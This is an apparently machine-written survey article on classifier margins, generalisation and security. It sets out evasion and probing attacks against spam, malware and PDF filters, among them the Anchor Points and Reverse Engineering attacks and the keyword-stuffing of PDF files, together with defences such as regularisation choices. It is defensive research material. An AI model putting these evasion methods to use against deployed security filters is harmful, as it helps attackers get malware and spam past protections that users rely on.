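# Generalisation margins and security in classifiers

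## Classifiers, margins and evasion attacks

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. Many security products rely on one. For example, a spam filter accepts or rejects emails, and a malware filter accepts or rejects files. Engineers usually build such filters by machine learning, in which a computer derives the rule from labelled examples instead of a person writing it. The examples are a small fraction of all possible emails or files, so the rule also labels inputs that resemble none of them. Some researchers argue that this gives attackers opportunities to evade the filter. Others answer that a rule whose boundary lies far from the examples is harder to fool, or that a rule drawn tightly around the legitimate examples leads to more harm once an attacker gets past it.

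*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes older detectors that matched signatures, which are fixed strings taken from known attacks. Attackers evaded these detectors by making small edits to their code, so engineers brought in machine learning to catch variants that nobody had recorded yet. Generalisation, the correct classification of inputs that were not in the training data, is therefore the reason for using a learned filter, and anyone who calls it a security problem has to propose an alternative.

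### From examples to a boundary

A simple spam filter might measure only two features of a message, how often the word "cheap" appears and how many links it contains. These features turn every message into a point on a plane. The training data are past messages with known labels. Suppose there are just two, a legitimate message with one use of "cheap" and one link, and a spam message with three uses of "cheap" and two links. The learning program has to draw a line between the two points. This line is the decision boundary, and the filter accepts everything on one side and rejects everything on the other.

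The accepted region is everything on the accepting side of the boundary, including areas with no training messages. The classifier must still accept or reject a message with five links and without the word "cheap", and neither example gives much guidance about which.

Real filters do the same thing with more features. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, describe each file by up to 2,568 numbers, including its size, fields from its header and the presence of certain strings. They trained a malware classifier on about 2.6 million files that first appeared on the scanning service VirusTotal over 52 weeks, then tested it on 606,000 files from the following 12 weeks. With false alarms (legitimate inputs that the classifier rejects) limited to 1%, it caught 94.48% of the malicious files. Their classifier combines many decision trees, so its boundary is stepped rather than straight,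 but it still divides the space of possible files into an accepted and a rejected part.

### The assumption that attackers break

The figure of 94.48% predicts future performance only if future files resemble the test files. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) write this assumption, usually called stationarity, as an equality between the training and test probability distributions, so both have the same mix of labels and the same distribution of features within each label. Cross-validation, a standard way of measuring accuracy, relies on this assumption because it repeatedly splits a single dataset into training and test sets.

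Data can drift for innocent reasons, but an attacker changes them on purpose. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) point out in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* that attackers gain nothing from inputs that the filter blocks. Next month's spam therefore depends on what the filter rejects this month. Biggio and colleagues give the example of image spam. In 2006 spammers began to put their text into attached pictures, where text filters could not read it. Filter designers added software that extracts text from pictures, and the spammers responded by covering the pictures with random noise.

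A second test in EMBER2024 gives some idea of how much worse a classifier does on malware that evades detection. Joyce and colleagues ran their classifier on 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal had detected at first, together with the harmless files from the ordinary test. The chance that a random malicious file got a more suspicious score than a random harmless one was 0.9969 in the ordinary test and 0.9542 in the harder one, so the rate of wrong orderings rose from about 3 in 1,000 to about 46 in 1,000. Joyce and colleagues put more weight on the area under the precision-recall curve, which fell from 0.9971 to 0.5722. Part of that fall happened because malicious files made up half of the ordinary test and only about 2% of the harder one. Having evaded other products was enough to make these files much harder than average, even though nobody built them to beat this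 particular classifier.

### The margin and the support vector machine

A linear classifier computes a score, w·x + b, where x is the list of features, w a list of weights and b a constant. For the two training messages above, a good choice is

score = 0.8 × (number of "cheap"s) + 0.4 × (number of links) − 2.2

with rejection for any score of zero or more. The legitimate message scores −1 and the spam message scores +1. To turn a score into a distance from the boundary, divide it by the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖, which is about 0.894 here. Both messages lie about 1.12 from the line.

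The margin is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training points, so this filter has a margin of 1.12. Many other lines would also separate the two messages. For example, a filter that didn't use the word "cheap" and had its boundary at 1.5 links would also make no mistakes on the training data, but its margin would be only 0.5.

The support vector machine, or SVM, is a learning method that looks for the widest margin. In its common "soft-margin" form it solves this problem:

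minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every training point i

Here yᵢ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. If every ξᵢ is zero, the constraint requires each training message to score at least 1 in the right direction. This puts the nearest messages at a distance of 1/‖w‖ from the line, so shrinking ‖w‖ widens the margin. The regularisation term, ½‖w‖², penalises the rule itself, regardless of its errors. Each slack variable ξᵢ measures how far message i falls short of the required score, and C sets how heavily the objective penalises these shortfalls. With a large C, the SVM fits nearly every example, even if this makes the margin narrow. With a small C, the margin stays wide, but some messages fall too close to the line or on the wrong side of it.

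Intuitively, a wide margin helps with new messages because it makes a lucky fit to the training data less likely. A line with plenty of room on both sides can tilt a little without changing the label of any training point. Many lines then behave alike on the data, so a mathematician can replace the infinite set of possible lines with a finite list of representatives. If the list is short, it is unlikely that any line on it fits the training data by luck and then fails on new data. A narrow margin needs a much longer list, which makes such a failure more likely.

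Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, make this exact. Scale the inputs so that none is longer than 1, and suppose that all n training points lie on the correct side of the boundary at a distance of at least γ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data,

error rate on new data ≤ c × [ ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ]

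where c is a fixed constant, and the margin γ must be at least 1/√n. The quantity that matters is γ²n: halve the margin, and it takes about four times as many examples to get the same guarantee. The number of features does not appear at all, which helps to explain how an SVM can cope with thousands of them. Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved the first result of this kind in 1999. The new bound leaves no room for improvement beyond the constant, since Grønlund and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that for some distributions the error really is that large.

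In this theorem, however, "new data" means fresh draws from the distribution that produced the training data. The guarantee does not cover a message that somebody designed after studying the filter.

### Three things called margin

The literature on attacks uses the word "margin" for at least three quantities.

One meaning of "margin" is the strip around the boundary where the score lies between −1 and +1. Its width is 2/‖w‖, or about 2.24 in the spam example, which is twice the distance from the line to the nearest training message. When the SVM uses slack variables, some training points lie inside this strip. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017), a paper on detecting when incoming data have changed, treats the whole strip as the margin and counts how many new inputs fall inside it.

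Margin can also mean a single input's distance to the boundary, which is the size of the smallest change that would alter its label. Larsen and Schalburg call this the margin on a point, and make it positive if the classifier labels the point correctly and negative if not. It can be tiny even when the classifier's margin is wide. In the example, a new message with two uses of "cheap" and two links scores 0.2 and lies only 0.22 from the line, although every training message is at least 1.12 away.

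The last is a region where the members of an ensemble, a group of classifiers that vote, disagree. The members are often trained on different subsets of the features. For example, a member that counts only links would reject the five-link message, while one that counts only uses of "cheap" would accept it. Decision trees that return only a label have no strip around the boundary to measure, so *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* uses a "pseudo-margin" instead. In its experiments, 20 trees each used half of the features, and an input fell in the pseudo-margin if the averaged probabilities of the two labels differed by 0.5 or less, which means a split no wider than 75 to 25. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) call such regions "margins or blindspots" in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*.

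That last phrase conflates two ideas. A blind spot, in the stricter sense, is a part of the accepted region that holds little or no legitimate data, and the ensemble's members can still agree on inputs there. In one synthetic test in the 2017 paper, the data shifted in all features at once. The ensemble's error rate rose by 50 percentage points, but the share of inputs in the region of disagreement did not change, because the members made the same errors.

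Writers disagree about margins and security partly because they use "margin" for different quantities. For SVMs, a wide margin is what the method aims to produce, whereas for ensembles, a large margin means that a large part of the input space gets its label from a guess. A large margin in one sense can therefore protect a filter while a large margin in the other sense endangers it. Agreeing on terms would still leave open how much harm an attacker can do in regions where the classifier has no data.

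### Evasion, probing and two kinds of attacker

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) distinguish attacks that tamper with the training data from attacks that leave training alone. The first kind, poisoning, is a serious problem with its own literature, but it concerns how a classifier becomes wrong during training. The argument about margins concerns evasion attacks, in which someone designs a malicious input so that a trained classifier accepts it.

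A spammer can do this by writing "che4p" for "cheap", an example from Biggio and colleagues. The spam message with three "cheap"s and two links scores 1. After one misspelling it scores 0.2, and the filter still rejects it. After two it scores −0.6 and gets through, though a human reader understands it as well as before.

The spammer can find this out without knowing the weights by probing, which means sending inputs to a deployed classifier and learning from whether it accepts or rejects them. In the simplest version, described by Sethi and Kantardzic, the spammer sends two emails that differ only in the word "Sale". If the filter blocks only the one that contains it, the word matters. Probes travel through the same channel as ordinary mail, so the defender cannot easily block them. The US standards institute NIST (2025) reports that recent attacks that use only a classifier's answers typically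 need fewer than 1,000 queries. Real attackers often use cruder methods. NIST cites a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 evasion attempts among them, which relied on simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

Attackers also differ in what result they will accept. A minimal-change attack starts from a fixed malicious input and alters it as little as possible. The spammer with the misspellings has a particular advertisement to deliver, and every alteration risks spoiling it. In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012) give the example of a credit card thief who can pass for the card's owner by spending modestly, but makes less money that way. They model this trade-off with what they call a restrained attack, in which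 each feature may move only part of the way towards a legitimate target. The further the feature is from the target, the smaller the fraction of that distance it may move.

In a free-search attack, the attacker will use any accepted input, however far it is from the starting point. At its most aggressive setting, the "free-range" model of Zhou and colleagues lets every feature take any value between its minimum and maximum. Such an attacker could use the message with five links and no "cheap". It scores −0.2, so the filter accepts it, although it looks like neither of the training messages. Sethi and Kantardzic complained in 2017 that researchers had largely ignored such attacks and had assumed that an attacker gives up when the nearest accepted input is too far away.

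The two are usually called "targeted" and "indiscriminate", and Huang and colleagues treat them as the ends of a continuous scale. The word "targeted" can be confusing because NIST uses it differently, for evasion attacks in which the attacker chooses which wrong label the classifier will give. With a filter that can only accept or reject, the attacker has only one wrong label to choose.

An attacker who wants to change their own input as little as possible is hindered by its distance from the decision boundary, so a wide margin looks like protection. An attacker who is free to search for any accepted input has no starting point from which to measure that distance, so the size of the accepted region matters more.

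## The case that generalisation gives attackers room

In *When Good Machine Learning Leads to Bad Security*, Kantardzic and Sethi (2018) acknowledge that learned filters are replacing hand-written rules because they generalise, but warn against naively applying machine learning principles to security. In several related papers, they and their colleagues argue that attackers can exploit generalisation itself.

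The argument is that training data fill very little of the space of possible inputs, but the learning program still has to label the rest. A program that learns to separate two classes often labels a large part of this empty space as legitimate, and an attacker needs to find only one usable point there.

### How empty space gets a label

Training data can leave almost all of a classifier's feature space empty. KDD99, a standard dataset of network connections, has 494,021 records with 41 features each. Splitting the range of every feature in half divides the space into 2⁴¹ cells, about 2.2 trillion. Even if every record fell into its own cell, fewer than one cell in four million would contain any data. Many of the empty cells describe connections that could never happen, but a classifier trained on KDD99 still labels them. A National Academies publication points out that classic machine learning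 assumes there are no unknown classes and labels the entire feature space.

Training an SVM minimises ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, where each slack variable ξᵢ belongs to a training point. A region without training points therefore adds nothing to the sum, whichever label it has. The boundary is chosen to separate the training data while keeping ‖w‖ small, and empty regions get their labels as a by-product.

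*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) explains the same thing in terms of probability. For many classifiers, the score in effect estimates how likely an input with given features is to be legitimate. It doesn't measure how common such inputs are, written p(x). Where p(x) is close to zero, mistakes barely affect the average error, so training does little to constrain the score, especially when the training set is small. Biggio and colleagues call regions with low p(x) that the classifier labels legitimate "blind spots".

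An example from Sethi and colleagues shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose every feature is a yes-or-no question, and the training data contain one legitimate example with all yeses and one malicious example with all noes. With ten features, there are 1,024 possible inputs. A rule based only on the first feature accepts 512 of them, a rule that rejects only the malicious example itself accepts 1,023, and a rule that requires ten yeses accepts one. All three rules label the training data perfectly, but an attacker who guesses at random gets past them with probabilities of 1/2, 1023/1024 and 1/1024 respectively.

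A score that training leaves unconstrained can also come out on the rejecting side, so an attacker needs some way of finding a blind spot before using it. The attack by Biggio and colleagues starts from a malicious input and repeatedly makes the small change that lowers the suspicion score fastest, up to a limit on the total change. Sometimes it drifted into a flat, empty region where the classifier still rejected the input and no small change helped, so they added a term that pulls the attack towards known legitimate examples.

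Evading a linear classifier can be easy. Biggio and colleagues trained filters to detect malicious PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 harmless files and the counts of about 100 keywords as features. Their simulated attacker could add keywords but not remove any, because removing objects can corrupt the file. With the false alarm rate fixed at 0.5%, a linear SVM accepted nearly all the malicious files once the attacker had added between five and ten keywords. Each added copy of a keyword changes a linear score by the same amount, however unusual the file has become, so the attacker's best move was to keep adding the same one. This was usually "/Linearized", which occurs mainly in legitimate files. An SVM with a curved boundary took somewhat more added keywords to evade.

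Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) point out in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* that the defender's choice of classifier partly determines where future attacks will fall, because an attack succeeds only where the deployed classifier accepts it. They grant that a restrictive classifier based on many features is harder to evade at first, since the attacker has to imitate most characteristics of legitimate data at once, but they object to such classifiers on other grounds.

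### A cube with ten features

Sethi and colleagues also built an artificial dataset that allows exact calculation. Each input has ten features between 0 and 1, so the possible inputs form a ten-dimensional cube with a volume of 1. In every feature, legitimate inputs are normally distributed around 0.75 and malicious ones around 0.25, both with a standard deviation of 0.05.

The boundary with the widest margin lies halfway between the two clusters, where the ten features add up to 5. The filter accepts any input with a larger sum, so by symmetry it accepts exactly half of the cube. It makes practically no mistakes on either class. For legitimate inputs, the sum averages 7.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.16 (0.05 × √10), so the boundary is almost 16 standard deviations away.

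Now take a filter that accepts an input only if every feature lies between 0.6 and 0.9, which is three standard deviations either side of the legitimate average. Its accepted region is a box with a volume of

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000059

or about 1/169,000 of the cube. The price is a few false alarms. A single feature of a legitimate input falls inside its range with probability 0.9973, so all ten do so with probability 0.9973¹⁰ ≈ 0.973, and the filter rejects about 2.7% of legitimate inputs.

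The halfway boundary accepts about 85,000 times as much space as the box to let in that last 2.7%, and nearly all of that space is a blind spot. For example, the corner of the cube where every feature equals 1 is five standard deviations from the legitimate average in each of the ten features, so no legitimate input will turn up there. Yet the corner is twice as far from the boundary as the centre of the legitimate data is, so the linear score marks it as more clearly legitimate than that centre.

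An attacker who picks points at random needs two attempts on average against the halfway boundary and 169,000 against the box. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of hitting the box at least once is about 0.6%. This difference depends heavily on the number of features. With only two, the box would fill 9% of the square, and an attacker would need about 11 attempts on average.

Like the box, the remedy that Biggio and colleagues suggest would enclose the legitimate data more tightly. The training objective would penalise a classifier for accepting regions with low p(x). The attacker would then have to imitate legitimate inputs, which may be impossible, since a malicious PDF must still contain a working exploit. In their work on SVMs, they make this a general guideline for designers and add that the attacker may be unable to change some features at all. In both works, they warn that a tighter boundary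 may cause more false alarms.

### Finding the accepted region by probing

Sethi and Kantardzic designed two free-search attacks to test what an attacker could do with 1,000 probes by searching more systematically than random guessing. Their simulated attacker knows which features the classifier uses and their ranges, but has no access to the training data and doesn't know the type of classifier. Both attacks have three stages: seed, explore and exploit.

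The Anchor Points attack needs a single accepted input as its seed. A spammer could take a legitimate email from their own inbox, but in the experiments the attacker simply submitted random points until the classifier accepted one. To explore, the attacker picks an input that the classifier has already accepted, adds random noise to every feature and submits the result. If the classifier accepts this too, it becomes another "anchor point" from which later probes can start. The noise has a standard deviation of

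0.1 + 0.4 × (share of probes accepted so far)

so the search takes large steps while it is going well and smaller ones when it runs into rejections.

In the exploit stage, the attacker picks two anchor points, adds noise to each (with a standard deviation of 0.1) and submits a random point on the straight line between them. They can repeat this as often as they like. The method works particularly well against linear classifiers, because the line between two accepted points never leaves the accepted region and only the noise can make an attack fail.

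In the Reverse Engineering attack, the attacker tries to learn where the boundary is and needs one accepted and one rejected input to start. For each probe, the attacker takes one point of each kind, goes to the midpoint between them and moves a random distance of up to 0.25 at right angles to the line between them. The boundary must cross that line somewhere, so the probes gather near the boundary and spread out along it. The attacker then trains a linear SVM on the classifier's answers.

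The attacker can freely query this copy, or surrogate, so they can run the Anchor Points search on it instead of the real classifier for as long as they want. They can also use much more noise in the final attacks (a standard deviation of 0.5), because they can first check candidates on the surrogate.

### Results on ten datasets

Sethi and Kantardzic ran both attacks on ten datasets with between 8 and 61 features, all scaled to between 0 and 1. Seven are general datasets, such as medical records and images of handwritten digits, that have no real attackers. The other three come from security: Spambase (4,600 emails), KDD99 (the network connections mentioned above) and CAPTCHA (the mouse movements of humans and bots). In each run the attacker sent 1,000 probes and then 2,000 attacks, and the published figures are averages over 30 runs. They measured the effective attack rate, which is the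 share of submitted attack inputs that the classifier accepts. Every accepted input counts as a success, whether or not a real attacker could do harm with it.

Finding seeds was easy. Against a linear SVM, the attacker needed fewer than 50 random points on average for every dataset, and only about three for the one on diabetes. These counts also give a rough idea of how large the accepted regions were. If the classifier accepts a share p of random points, it takes on average

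1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1

of them to get one accepted and one rejected point. For p = 1/2 this comes to 3. In Qsar, a dataset of chemical compounds, the attacker needed 49.5, which fits a split of about 98% to 2%. The classifier went on to accept 99% of the exploration probes, so the rejected points were probably the scarce ones. This suggests that the linear SVM for Qsar labelled nearly the whole cube legitimate.

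The mean effective attack rate against linear SVMs was 97.7% for Anchor Points and 91.2% for Reverse Engineering. The CAPTCHA classifier was 100% accurate in cross-validation, but it accepted 99% of the Anchor Points attacks and 97% of the Reverse Engineering attacks. In *'Security Theater'*, a shorter account of the same two attacks, Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2017) conclude that high accuracy creates a false sense of security.

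Attacks could succeed even when the surrogate was a poor copy. On KDD99, the surrogate labelled only 55% of the original data correctly, but 93% of the attacks designed with its help succeeded. The attacker needs to find only part of the accepted region, not the whole boundary, and this is easier when the region is larger.

Sethi and Kantardzic repeated the attacks on four kinds of non-linear classifier. One was k-nearest neighbours, which gives an input the majority label of the three closest training points. The others were an SVM with a curved boundary, a decision tree and a random forest, in which 50 trees vote. Averaging the published rates over the ten datasets gives the following picture:

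| Classifier | Anchor Points, mean | Anchor Points, lowest | Reverse Engineering, mean | Reverse Engineering, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.98 | 0.93 (Spambase) | 0.91 | 0.71 (Spambase) |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.97 | 0.89 (digits) | 0.93 | 0.78 (credit) |
| Curved SVM | 0.93 | 0.48 (Spambase) | 0.86 | 0.50 (theorem proving) |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.08 (Spambase) | 0.62 | 0.11 (Spambase) |
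| Random forest | 0.90 | 0.62 (theorem proving) | 0.73 | 0.27 (KDD99) |

The decision tree on Spambase is the most striking exception, with rates of 0.08 and 0.11. According to Sethi and Kantardzic, this tree relied on a few key features, while the attacks spread random changes over all 57. Most Spambase features are also heavily skewed, so drawing values evenly from the full range is a poor way to search. The researchers suggest that a smaller exploitation radius and some reverse engineering could make up for this.

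However, a random forest trained on the same emails accepted 99% of the Anchor Points attacks and 98% of the Reverse Engineering attacks. The skewed features can't explain this difference, since both classifiers had them. The difference fits the idea that labels far from the data are a by-product of the learning method. But it also means that a two-class classifier doesn't always leave the attacker much room, at least not where a general-purpose search will find it.

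Trees and forests also account for all five cases, out of 40, in which the Reverse Engineering attack on a non-linear classifier had a success rate below 50%. A linear surrogate only roughly approximates their stepped boundaries. On the three datasets where the attack had done worst against linear SVMs, more probing raised its success rate to about 85% at around 1,500 probes, where it levelled off.

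The experimenters had built all of these classifiers themselves. To test the attacks on somebody else's system, they used Google's Cloud Prediction service, which trained a classifier on whatever data a customer uploaded and did not disclose its method. They uploaded the three security datasets and attacked the resulting classifiers with the same 1,000 probes. The Anchor Points attack had effective attack rates of 100% on Spambase, 100% on KDD99 and 99% on CAPTCHA. Reverse Engineering reached 100%, 100% and 97%. Its 100% on Spambase came from a surrogate that labelled only 48.1% of the original emails correctly.

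A defender might try to disrupt the attacker's search by giving unreliable answers. Sethi and colleagues tested this with an ensemble that accepted each input with a probability equal to the share of votes for "legitimate". This lowered the effective attack rate by an average of 22.9% across five datasets. The attacker then sent every probe five times and trusted only inputs that the ensemble accepted each time, which raised the rate again by 16.7% but required more probes.

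### A supply of different attacks

An attacker needs only one accepted point to get past the filter once, but may need more to keep doing so. Sethi and Kantardzic point out that a defender who notices an attack can blacklist it, so that sending the same input again achieves nothing. Modern blacklists also catch near copies. The size of the accepted region therefore also matters, because a large region can supply attacks that have little in common.

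To test this, Sethi and Kantardzic gave the defender a blacklist of all 2,000 attacks from the first round. The blacklist blocked any new input within 0.1 × √d of an old attack, where d is the number of features. The attacker, unaware of the blacklist, produced 2,000 more attacks from the same exploration data. The blacklist stopped 45% of the Anchor Points attacks on average. On eight of the ten datasets, it stopped none of the Reverse Engineering attacks.

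The spacing between attacks explains the difference. Sethi and Kantardzic measured it by connecting all successful attacks in the shortest possible network and averaging the length of the links. On Spambase, the average link was 0.79 for Anchor Points and 1.39 for Reverse Engineering, while the blacklist had a radius of about 0.76. A larger radius would have caught more attacks but also blocked more legitimate inputs.

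The experiment leaves out retraining, which a real defender would do next. Sethi and Kantardzic treat the need to retrain as a success for the attacker, because the defender must then collect new labelled data and perhaps design new features.

### Where margin width comes in

Sethi and colleagues connect the accepted region to the margin. An SVM with the usual penalty, ½‖w‖², spreads its weights over many features, which makes it less sensitive to stray changes and produces what they call "wide generalization margins". Researchers often recommend such models as robust. But Sethi and colleagues argue that how easily a free-search attacker can evade a classifier depends on how much space it accepts, and that in this respect the robust model is no better than a simple one that relies on few features.

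This is exactly true in the ten-feature cube. A filter that uses one feature and accepts values above 0.5 has a boundary 0.25 from the centre of the legitimate data. The halfway boundary that uses all ten features is 0.79 away, more than three times as far. Both filters accept half of the cube, so an attacker's random guesses get past them equally often.

Sethi and colleagues found much the same on one artificial and four real datasets. They compared a single linear SVM, whose penalty favours using few features, to an ensemble of 50 linear SVMs that each saw a random half of the features. The effective attack rate of Anchor Points attacks differed by only 0.01 on average between the two, and the ensemble accepted between 93% and 99.6% of the attacks.

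This shows only that a robust classifier may not help against free search. The stronger claim, that wide margins make evasion easier, needs a comparison with a boundary closer to the legitimate data. Suppose the filter in the cube accepts inputs only if their features add up to more than 7 instead of 5. Its accepted region shrinks from 50% of the cube to about 1.3%, yet it rejects fewer than one legitimate input in a thousand. The margin is much narrower, with the boundary only 0.16 from the legitimate centre. An SVM maximises the margin, so it chooses the boundary at 5 instead, which leaves the attacker about 37 times as much space.

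But a narrow margin can leave even more space than a wide one. If the filter accepts any sum above 3, the margin is as narrow as before, with the boundary close to the malicious data, and the accepted region covers 98.7% of the cube. The space open to a free-search attacker depends on which side of the gap the boundary is on.

The experiments with the Anchor Points and Reverse Engineering attacks compared whole classifiers that differed in many ways, and none varied the width of the margin directly. The closest comparison to the box and the halfway boundary is between a linear SVM and a one-class classifier, which encloses the training data of one class and rejects everything outside. On the artificial data with ten features, Anchor Points attacks had an effective attack rate of 0.99 against the linear SVM and 0.04 against the one-class classifier. With two features the rates were 0.89 and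 0.56, a smaller gap, as expected from the volumes. On the CAPTCHA data, however, the one-class classifier still accepted 88% of the attacks, compared with 99% for the linear SVM, so enclosing the legitimate data does not guarantee that the attacker has little room.

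## The case that a wide margin protects

The case for wide margins starts with the minimal-change attack, in which an attacker alters a particular malicious input just enough to move it across the classifier's decision boundary. The further the input is from the boundary, the more the attacker has to change, and the more likely the input is to stop working as spam or malware.

### How far a limited change can move the score

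Take a linear filter with the score g(x) = w·x + b, which rejects any input that scores zero or more. The attacker replaces the malicious input x with x′, and the distance between the two is at most d. The score then falls by

g(x) − g(x′) = w·(x − x′) ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖w‖ × d

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It becomes an equality when the attacker moves the input straight toward the boundary, changing each feature in proportion to its weight. The lowest score within reach is therefore g(x) − ‖w‖d, and the attack fails whenever d is smaller than g(x)/‖w‖, the input's distance to the boundary.

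In the spam filter from earlier, ‖w‖ is 0.894 and the spam message scores 1, so it lies 1.12 from the boundary. A spammer who can move the message a distance of at most d = 1 can lower the score only to 0.11, and the filter still rejects the message. If d is 1.2, the score can fall to −0.07. The shortest route to the boundary removes half a link for every "cheap", because links have half the weight. Links only come in whole numbers, so in practice the spammer would misspell one "cheap" and drop one link, which gives a score of −0.2.

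The bound covers every change within the budget, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, and it holds even if the attacker knows all the weights. When no training point needs slack, an SVM's wide margin guarantees a minimum distance from the decision boundary for every malicious training point, though new malicious inputs can lie closer.

### Regularisation as a defence against disturbance

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the SVM's regularisation term does more than discourage complicated rules. They imagined an adversary who may shift each training point xᵢ by some amount δᵢ, as long as the sizes of all the shifts add up to no more than c. The defender wants the linear rule with the smallest total slack after the adversary has done its worst:

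minimise over w and b: the maximum, over all shifts with Σᵢ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c, of Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b))

If no straight boundary separates the two classes perfectly, this problem has exactly the same solutions as

minimise over w and b: c‖w‖ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

The second problem has no adversary. It is the ordinary SVM with ‖w‖ in place of ½‖w‖², and Xu and colleagues point out that the two versions give the same classifiers once the trade-off constant is adjusted.

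Because the classes overlap, any rule leaves at least one training point on the wrong side. That point's slack is already positive and grows with every further push in the wrong direction, so if the adversary uses the whole budget on it, the total slack rises by c‖w‖. Spreading the budget over several points can't raise the total further, because no point's slack can rise by more than ‖w‖ times its share of the budget. The worst case is therefore the ordinary slack plus c‖w‖, whichever rule the defender picks.

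Xu and colleagues then used this result to explain generalisation. With enough data, nearly every test point has a training point of the same label close by, so the test set resembles a slightly disturbed copy of the training set. A rule that tolerates small disturbances will therefore do well on both sets. If this is right, generalisation and resistance to small changes have a common source, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that generalising well makes a filter insecure.

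But the adversary in the theorem is much weaker than a real one. It has to share a budget of c across all the training points, so with 1,000 points and c = 1, it can move one point by 1 or all of them by 0.001 each. A spammer can alter every message by the full amount. Covering that would require c = 1,000, a penalty that Xu and colleagues consider overly conservative. They suggest that ordinary regularisation suits disturbances that are "noise-like and neutral rather than adversarial". The theorem also lets the adversary disturb both classes equally, while an evasion attacker moves only the malicious inputs.

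### The attacker's costs decide which penalty helps

So far the size of a change has meant straight-line distance, but other measures may suit some attackers better. A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes to all the features, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one feature. According to *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020), the ℓ1 norm fits an attacker who finds it easier to change a few features a lot than to change most of them slightly. Misspelling words in an email is an attack of this kind. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) calls such attacks sparse, and attacks limited by the ℓ2 norm dense. On an image, a sparse attack looks like scattered specks and a dense one like a faint blur.

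Russu (2017), in *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, worked out the worst case for both dense and sparse attacks. A dense attack of size d lowers a linear score by at most d times the ℓ2 norm of the weights, as above. A sparse attack lowers the score most by putting its whole budget into the feature with the largest absolute weight, so the score falls by at most d times the ℓ∞ norm of w. A defender who expects sparse attacks should therefore penalise the largest absolute weight instead of ‖w‖₂. By the same reasoning, if the attacker may change every feature by up to d, the score can fall by d times the sum of the absolute weights, so the defender should penalise that sum.

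The two training messages from the spam example show how much this matters. The three rules below all score the legitimate message −1 and the spam message +1, but each minimises a different norm of the weights. The other columns give the spam message's distance to the boundary, measured in three ways.

| Weights ("cheap", links) | Penalty | Sum of changes (ℓ1) | Straight line (ℓ2) | Largest change (ℓ∞) |
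|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67, 0.67 | largest weight | **1.50** | 1.06 | 0.75 |
| 0.8, 0.4 | straight-line length | 1.25 | **1.12** | 0.83 |
| 1, 0 | sum of weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.00** |

Each rule is the best under one measure, and the rule that is best against sparse attacks is the worst against an attacker who can change every feature slightly. "The widest margin" therefore has meaning only for a given measure of the size of the attacker's changes.

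This also explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports that linear models with many zero weights are relatively robust to ℓ∞ attacks, but that sparsity has no such link to robustness under the ℓ2 norm. Russu found that sparse weights were a liability against attackers who change a few features a lot. When a rule relies on only a few features, it is obvious which ones to change first.

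Russu tested the theory on spam and on images of handwritten digits, with nines as the malicious class and eights as the legitimate one. He trained an ordinary SVM and an "infinity-norm" SVM, which penalises the largest weight, and measured how many malicious inputs each still caught under attack with false alarms held at 1%. The infinity-norm SVM was much more robust to sparse attacks on both datasets, while the ordinary SVM was more robust to dense attacks on the digits. After a sparse attack on one nine, the ordinary SVM scored it −0.216 and accepted it as an eight, while the infinity-norm SVM scored it 0.112 and did not. A dense attack on the same nine reversed the outcome, with scores of 0.213 from the ordinary SVM and −0.163 from the infinity-norm SVM.

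He also compared several penalties on malicious PDF files and spam. The infinity-norm SVM was again the most secure against sparse attacks. Its weights on the PDF data were all equally large, whereas an SVM that penalised the sum of the weights had set 91% of them to zero. The simulated attacker of Biggio and colleagues had done well by repeatedly adding the keyword "/Linearized". With equal weights, no keyword counts for more than the others, so the attacker loses this trick and has to add more keywords.

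### What regularisation did under attack

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) ran the most direct test of regularisation in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. They trained five learning methods twice each, once with weak regularisation (C = 100 for the linear SVM) and once with strong (C = 0.01). The task was again to tell eights from nines, with 5,900 training images, 1,000 test images and ten repetitions. The attacker knew the whole model and could change each image by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, so ε = 1 is enough to turn one black pixel white. Without an attack, every model misclassified at most 3% of the images. The table gives the error rates under attack.

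| Method | ε = 1, weak | ε = 1, strong | ε = 2, weak | ε = 2, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.96 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression | 0.89 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Ridge classifier | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
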